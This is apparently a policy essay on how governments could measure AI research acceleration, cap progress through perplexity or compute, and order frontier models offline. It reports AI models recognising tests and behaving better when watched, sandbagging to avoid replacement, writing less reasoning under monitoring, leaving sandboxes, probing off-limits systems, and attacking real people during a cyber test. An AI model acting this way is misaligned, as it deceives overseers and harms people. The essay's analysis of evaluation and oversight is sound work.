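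An agency could instead measure how quickly models are improving and estimate how much of any acceleration is due to AI. METR did this at Anthropic, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). A small team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

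The estimate is rough. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The comparison period also matters, and METR compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's 2025 policy used 2018 to 2024. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in pace, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, so a law with a threshold of two would have to specify whether it counted all acceleration or only the part that AI caused.

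Even so, the result is hard to dismiss as wishful thinking, because METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The team also found no clear bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. This finding bears directly on the argument about feedback loops, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

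METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help competitors do the same. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and to say where it had relied on redacted material. It also admitted that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

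A government could not easily base an order on evidence like that. The company would have seen all of it and the public hardly any of it, and a rival facing the same rule could not check whether the agency had treated both companies alike. Courts could solve this by reviewing the evidence in private, as they sometimes do with confidential material. But the agency would have to hold the data itself, whereas METR had it with Anthropic's permission.

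The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public and private accounts differed in emphasis. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it left readers with the wrong impression because it didn't tell them how close the estimate was to the threshold of two.

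METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a stronger claim after reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, saying in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz that it "looks like" the company had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

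Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Under its policy, either basis is enough. There is a strong case for acting on a forecast, because by the time a company has observed a sustained doubling, the models responsible are already in use. But forecasts are better suited to a company that wants to be cautious with its own products than to a government. An official who ordered a pause because of what a model's successor might do would have to defend a prediction in court against a developer that knows far more about its own plans.

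Companies have also used staff surveys as evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, and found that its employee survey gave little evidence either way. The sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the report.

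By late 2026 Anthropic was offering better measures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents' actions, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check its figures.

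### The dispute over perplexity

In late November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Their colleague Pachocki had suggested a simpler way to measure progress towards such limits, using perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss.

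Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Testers record the probability it gave to the word that actually came. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is the *n*-th root of 1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ), and the loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity.

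Suppose a model gives the next three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the model's perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Its loss is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, about 1.39. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5 and a loss of about 0.92.

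Perplexity is an attractive measure because predicting text well requires knowing a lot about whatever the text describes, so one number reflects a wide range of knowledge. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Cotra called it a natural metric to track and set limits around, and that another METR employee thought it clearly better than counting compute. Publishing its own figures also had a downside for OpenAI, because they show competitors where it stands.

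Those figures are the best argument against using perplexity alone. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart, but Mowshowitz observes that they differed little on OpenAI's graph. OpenAI improved its models greatly in that time, almost entirely through later training and the move to models that reason at length before answering. A perplexity cap set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have held back very little until late 2025.

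Kaplan made the same objection with figures for individual models. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, reproduces some of these figures. The capability index is Anthropic's version of a scale that combines results from many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
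| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Loss also doesn't reflect smaller differences in score between Anthropic's models. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can shift the number by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. The number also depends on how a model divides text into pieces, called tokens. In the example above, the first model gave the three words a combined probability of 1/64, for a perplexity of 4. If another model gave them the same probability but split them into six tokens, its perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, which is 2. Because a lower perplexity normally means a stronger model, a limit of 3 would permit the first model and ban the second,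 although both predicted the text equally well. A regulator could largely solve this by measuring loss per character on secret text chosen by someone other than the developer. At present each company uses its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the companies' curves, according to oaoage. Even the shape of OpenAI's curve is somewhat uncertain, because the company used only a small amount of text that it had kept out of training.

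The third objection is that a company barred from lowering its models' loss any further would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who most fears recursive self-improvement without human oversight, thinks this could be the more dangerous way to gain ability. OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face intrusion supports his view, since its reinforcement learning had sometimes rewarded a model for probing systems that were off limits.

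Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of closed models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure it would be, particularly once companies had a strong reason to look for gains elsewhere.

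Halving the pace would still be a considerable achievement, and few other proposals include any estimate. Pachocki and Kaplan also disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki wanted limits based on loss together with other measurements, and Kaplan would combine measures of overall ability, of a model's skill at evading monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. The last of these is the most relevant to superintelligence, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence on it.

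Perplexity seems more useful as a warning than as a limit. A sudden fall in a company's loss, like the one OpenAI's graph shows from GPT-5.3 onwards, is a good reason for officials to look more closely at the next model, but it is weak grounds for a ban on its own.

### Limiting the pace instead

Some lawmakers would avoid the measurement problem by limiting what goes into AI research. California's pending SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the most developed example. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026 with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta, and legislators will take it up in the session that begins in earnest in January (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

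The bill's two main rules would take effect on 1 April 2027. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a very large developer could use no more than a set percentage of its computing power for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running research agents. After finishing a model, the developer would also have to wait for a set period before using it to speed up such research. The rules would apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on this research in the past year and trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

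With a waiting period of three months, a company that finished a model on 1 May could sell it the same day but could not use it to help build a successor until 1 August. If the company changed the model's weights in June, the three months would start again. The waiting period would slow the feedback loop directly, without anyone having to decide how capable the model is. The bill does not yet specify the length of the wait or the percentage for the cap, so its effect could range from trivial to severe.

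A cap on the share of computing power used for research also has the weakness that it only delays growth in research, because a company can outgrow it by building more data centres. If a company devotes 60% of its computing power to research and the law allows 30%, its research computing falls by half, but returns to its earlier level once the company has doubled its total.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, so their criticisms carry more weight than their praise. They worry most about the exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 operations. A company could do its research with small new models, which may already be better than the larger, older ones that the waiting period would allow. They also point out that startups could do AI research with a big developer's newest model without waiting, and that the results might get back to that developer.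 Each developer could choose how to count its computing operations. Independent checks of the published figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

They hope the bill might gain a year or so, which they admit is quite optimistic. If the loopholes stay, a few months seems more likely.

From July 2027, SB 27 would let the state's Office of Emergency Services limit the rate of AI progress in other ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reads this as permitting limits on how fast capabilities grow, and possibly on how capable models can become. To enforce a limit on progress, the office would have to measure it, and it would face the same choice among task scores, benchmark trends and loss. It would have some data, because the bill would require developers to publish regular reports on their models' capabilities, their own use of computing power, and how much their employees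 think AI speeds up their work.

Two companion bills are also pending. AB 1, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would amend SB 53 to treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and place outside evaluators inside the companies. SB 11 would impose a moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described the moratorium in the package as temporary and aimed at self-improving AI, so someone would still have to decide when a company's use of AI in its research counts as self-improvement. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, could block much of this. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reported that the draft, which nobody had formally introduced, would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

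Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a much stricter plan in November 2025. No government has adopted their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Members would move large groups of AI chips into registered facilities, where inspectors could check how the chips were used.

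The ban would start at a tenth of the figure in SB 27 and the Sanders–Casar bill. At that level it would stop the training of almost any new frontier model, dangerous or harmless. The plan accepts this drawback so as not to rely on anyone recognising the dangerous ones in time. Inspectors can count chips much more reliably than they can judge whether a model is close to superintelligence, so the plan is better suited to two governments that distrust each other.

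But as methods improve, developers would be able to do more each year with the same 10^24 operations. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on more efficient training. This ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because ideas can be easier to hide and the same improvement that brings superintelligence nearer might also make a hospital's software cheaper to run. Officials would have to judge each line of research by what it could lead to, although limits on computing were meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

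## Why test results can mislead

Rules that don't directly limit computing power usually depend on testing the model itself, and a test can understate or overstate the danger. It may miss an ability or make a model look better behaved than it is, allowing a dangerous system to go on sale. It may also provoke misbehaviour that would never happen in ordinary use, which could get a useful product banned.

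### The same model with different software

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. It tests general problem-solving rather than dangerous capabilities, but it is the clearest published example of how much a score depends on the software around the model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November 2026 with the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). It scored 100% only with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

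Two earlier OpenAI models show the same pattern:

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July, public games only) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the July gap. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, as it does in its own products, the score nearly tripled.

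A model's score can also depend on how much reasoning effort it uses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapted set-up, it scored above 98% at both.

California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice, both in effect, don't set a trigger at a fixed benchmark score, and neither do the bills pending in Congress. But an agency writing detailed rules might well choose one, because a number looks objective. If it banned any model that scored above 80% on a test like this, GPT-6.2 Astra would be legal when tested with the standard set-up and illegal when tested with the settings OpenAI recommends, even though its weights were the same. An agency that used the standard set-up would approve the model, and customers could then get the prohibited performance by switching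 to the recommended settings.

A danger threshold should use the highest score that an outsider could realistically obtain, because a regulator wants to know what someone could do with the model, and an attacker will use whatever software works best. There is still a reasonable case for the lower score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result to the software around it, and a common set-up is a fair way to compare rival models.

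Software written to beat a particular test can make a model look more capable than it is. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, has suggested a workable limit. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out set-ups that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings open to every customer, provided testers report the settings and the cost.

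A legal threshold would also reverse the developer's incentives. OpenAI looked for the fault because its model's score was embarrassingly low. If a high score could get the model banned, the company would have no reason to look, and its engineers know best which settings bring out the model's ability. An agency would need testers whose job was to find the highest score, or a rule that companies must test with at least the settings they sell.

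Poor tools can affect tests of dangerous abilities too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on biology problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But the teams also had significant trouble with the product and its tools, which Anthropic thought was not necessarily the model's fault, so they might have done better with better tools.

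Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have counted as reaching it. Without an answer, nobody outside the company can judge whether the faulty tools affected the decision.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could distort tests of propensity. The model might behave better during a test than it would elsewhere, just as a driver slows down on spotting a speed camera.

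The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and found that in 96% of runs the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. AISI published the figure on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

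The 96% covers every run in which Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested. The model may have dismissed the idea in some of those runs or behaved no differently, so the figure makes a test that finds no dangerous behaviour harder to trust, but it is not an estimate of how often awareness changed the result.

The institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. This affects testing because evaluators often read a model's reasoning to find out whether it suspects a test. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning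 once told a monitor was watching.

Suspecting a test helps a model behave better for testers than for real users only if it can tell tests from real work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions. They showed each model a record and asked up to five questions about it, such as whether it seemed to come from a real need or a test. They chose the questions that worked best for each model.

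The measure, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

These scores probably overstate what the models would notice unprompted, because Li and colleagues asked them directly. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may differ from what a company's customers send. On the other hand, current models might score higher, because Anthropic has since replaced the best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, with stronger models.

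There is less evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it).

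Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated in most of the traps that peralice and colleagues built, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. An inspector who used only the traps would have thought it much more honest than it was. The work took only a few days, the added line was tried in a single environment, and the post describes its findings as very tentative. A regulator could repeat the experiment cheaply, though, and a large difference between the two versions of a task would be a good reason to distrust a low failure rate.

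Anthropic has looked for the same effect by applying interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to the records of an automated audit. Its investigators connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Another LessWrong writer, cheema (2026), complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because a regulator reading a low rate of misbehaviour needs to know how far to adjust it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

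One possible correction is to damp the internal signals that go with recognising a test and run the test again. Hua and colleagues (2025) found that this could shift a model's behaviour towards how it acts in real use, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). But *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that overall suppression is an unreliable target, because models interpret tests in different ways that affect their behaviour differently. A model that treats a test as a measure of its skill may act differently from one that treats it as a check for misbehaviour. Reducing overall test awareness could therefore leave the more important kind untouched.

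*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that the International AI Safety Report 2026 lists evaluation awareness as a key development of the past year. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. A law that relies on outside assessors would need to provide for cases where they decline to give an assessment. If a missing assessment counted as a pass, the models best at recognising tests would pass most easily.

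A model that recognises a test can also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Researchers have already observed this, including Zhang and colleagues, whose agents deliberately failed a knowledge test far more often when a high score would lead to their replacement. A capability trigger would attach the same kind of consequence to a high score. Detection is still unreliable, and Li and colleagues say that whether models answered their questions honestly is untested and an open problem.

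### Scenarios that provoke bad behaviour

Developers can seriously object that tests may overstate how dangerous their models are. Testers choose the situation, switch off the safeguards and sometimes leave the model no harmless way to succeed. If they try enough situations, they will find one in which it misbehaves, so the rate they report depends partly on their ingenuity. A model may also recognise that its surroundings are fake and, like someone stealing a car in a video game, misbehave because its actions have no consequences. Li and colleagues accept this possibility. If that happened, officials who acted on the result would be punishing a developer for something its customers will never see.

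The institute's incident in July, when its testers gave Mythos 5 internet access with some filters off, partly supports this objection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unapproved actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%. But Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that the institute conceded its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". The same rate should therefore not be expected in ordinary customers' sessions. Anthropic has likewise cautioned that rates from its simulations do not predict real-world behaviour, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

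Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute then tested the video-game explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and examined both what the model did and how it answered questions about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

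iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* gives an example from the original records. The model's reasoning described GitHub, the site where programmers share code, as probably "genuinely real", but the model still appears to have concluded that the developers it found there were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a belief that a model adopts whenever it is convenient does little to excuse the behaviour, as the four incidents at Anthropic had already suggested.

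The experiments show that the model will attack outsiders under some conditions, but not how often customers create those conditions, so the 21% figure does not predict how often attacks will happen in actual use. An official could reasonably use such a result to demand an investigation or tighter limits on what the model can access. The result would only weakly support a ban on models above a fixed failure rate, unless the test conditions resembled the use that the ban was meant to govern.

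The same uncertainty affects good results. Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer ones behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the two disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. The newer models are safer to use if training explains the improvement, but if awareness explains it, the improvement may disappear outside the laboratory.

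More realistic tests should reduce both errors, because they give a model less reason to perform for the testers or treat the task as a game. AISI built a tool, based on the open-source testing framework Petri, that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. The institute found that models considered whether they were being tested much less often with this tool than with Petri. Its later 96% result suggests that testers will have to keep making tests more realistic as models improve.

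### Changes after the test

An accurate test result can go out of date before anyone acts on it. METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. By then, METR was already referring readers to a newer assessment of Anthropic that drew on much more internal information.

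Seven weeks is fast for a government but slow compared with Anthropic's releases, since the company released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within a few months. The institute didn't see all of them in advance. Ticong reported that Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release. A finding about one version is only indirect evidence about the next, even when their names are nearly the same.

A model can become more capable without any change to its weights if people give it better software, such as a way to keep notes, search the web or divide a job among several copies. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, this kind of software, called scaffolding, remains a key factor in advancing what AI can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled between OpenAI's two settings, without any further training.

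Outsiders can build such tools too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official software. By December, a team called Tufa Labs had scored 72.56% in a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, where all the winning entries were open source and could run offline, according to Faisal. The competition and the main leaderboard may not be strictly comparable, but scoring differences alone do not explain a gap that large. An agency that had found the ability absent in the spring would have had to reconsider by the end of the year, when some of the software was free to copy.

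Further training can change a model's behaviour as well as its skills. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. A propensity test halfway through would have tested a noticeably different model. The much lower rate at which Mythos 5.2 left Anthropic's weakened sandbox suggests that training can also improve behaviour, so an old result can overstate a model's risk as well as understate it.

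Cheaper computing makes an existing ability easier to use. Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult intrusion in 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. Testers who try it ten times have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.98^10), while someone who tries it 200 times has about a 98% chance. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, 200 attempts will cost what 20 did at the time of the test, so many more people will be able to afford them even though the model is no more skilful.

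The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release is still necessary but can't be the main means of control. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and repeatedly renewing their authorisation. This is sensible, though authorisation would need to be renewed after major changes in tools and prices as well as after new versions of the model, and all the testing would need funding.

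Renewal also works only while the developer controls the model, and a company that publishes the weights gives up that control. The test before publication therefore has to be harder than the one for a closed model. Testers should give the model the tools and extra training that a determined outsider could afford over the next year or two, although they will have to guess what those will be.

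## From a test result to a government order

An official with an alarming test result must decide whether to stop the model, even though the result could overstate or understate the danger. US federal law has no procedure designed for that decision. When the Commerce Department faced it in June 2026, it used export-control law, and two new Anthropic models went offline for nearly three weeks. The proposals now in Congress would set deadlines and give developers a way to object, but they differ on how much officials must prove before a model goes offline.

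### A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which the U.S. House of Representatives has not passed, has the most detailed procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. In an emergency, the Secretary could serve a provisional order before making that finding, based on a preliminary determination. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March 2027, and both sides use nearly all the time the bill gives them.

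| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 11 March | 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 10 April | 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 14 April | 44 | The Secretary issues a final order |
| 15 April | 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed without a final order |
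| 13 July | 134 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

This timetable is tight for the government. A provisional order ends seven days after the Secretary decides the hearing or on day 45, whichever comes first, so a Secretary who takes the full 30 days to decide has less than a week to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses the date, the developer can put the model back on sale, and a new provisional order would need materially different facts. The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal needs a new written finding based on the facts at that time. A government could therefore keep a model offline for years, but it would have to justify doing so about four times a year.

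The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary issues an order. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent, but must explain why in writing.

At the hearing, the government bears the burden of proof and must show the developer everything it relied on. But it has to prove only that "adequate evidence supports the order", and the bill does not define "adequate". The Secretary also decides the outcome, so few developers would expect to win.

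A developer can normally go to court only after a final order. The federal district court in Washington could then overturn the order if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, which is the usual standard for agency decisions. Judges ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, and they often defer to the agency on technical questions. Suing doesn't suspend the order. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order risks up to 10 years in prison.

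The procedure is weakest in its first 45 days. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The Secretary doesn't have to publish provisional orders, though committees in Congress must get a copy within three days. Some delay before review is reasonable, because an emergency power has to work faster than a lawsuit. But six weeks is a long time to keep a product off the market without a judge looking at the evidence, and letting a developer go to court as soon as it loses the hearing would put little burden on the government.

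The Secretary could limit an order to particular users or uses, or make it apply only while a named safeguard is missing. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A developer therefore could not avoid the order by making a small change to the model and renaming it.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, also pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after a covered incident, such as a model interfering with a shutdown command in ordinary use. The company would have two days after receiving the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout. The company would also have 60 days after receiving the order to petition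 the federal appeals court in Washington, apparently without waiting for the Secretary's answer, so it could reach a judge much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act.

But the Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for an order, no burden of proof and no standard for the judges to apply. Lieu and Moran may have assumed that there would be less to argue about after an actual incident. An incident does show that something went wrong, but the length of a shutdown should depend on whether it is likely to happen again, and the two sides could argue about that for months.

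### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials two days later about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and at least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

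The order cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The order also covered foreigners of every nationality.

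Fortune (2026) reported a fuller explanation from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. He wrote on social media that a trusted partner had found the bypass and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds the possibility that China could copy the model through distillation, or training another model on its answers.

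The public evidence for an emergency was thin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave other models the tasks that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. It says that several less capable models found the same software flaws, and that every model tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen the report through Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

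Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but outsiders can check its claim about other models. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body.

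An administration official told Axios that no other model was as capable as Mythos, which is a better argument. A bypass that brings out only routine skills might bring out more dangerous ones once someone improves it. But that was equally true before the release, when the government had not objected, according to a source close to Anthropic.

The controls ended through negotiation. On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. These included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the department lifted the controls on both models.

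By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic said the government's testers had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the order achieved only a fix for one technique and some promises, mainly to give the government earlier access to future models.

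Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The Harvard Law Review essay raises more doubt, because a user abroad who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model itself. Mayer Brown notes that in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

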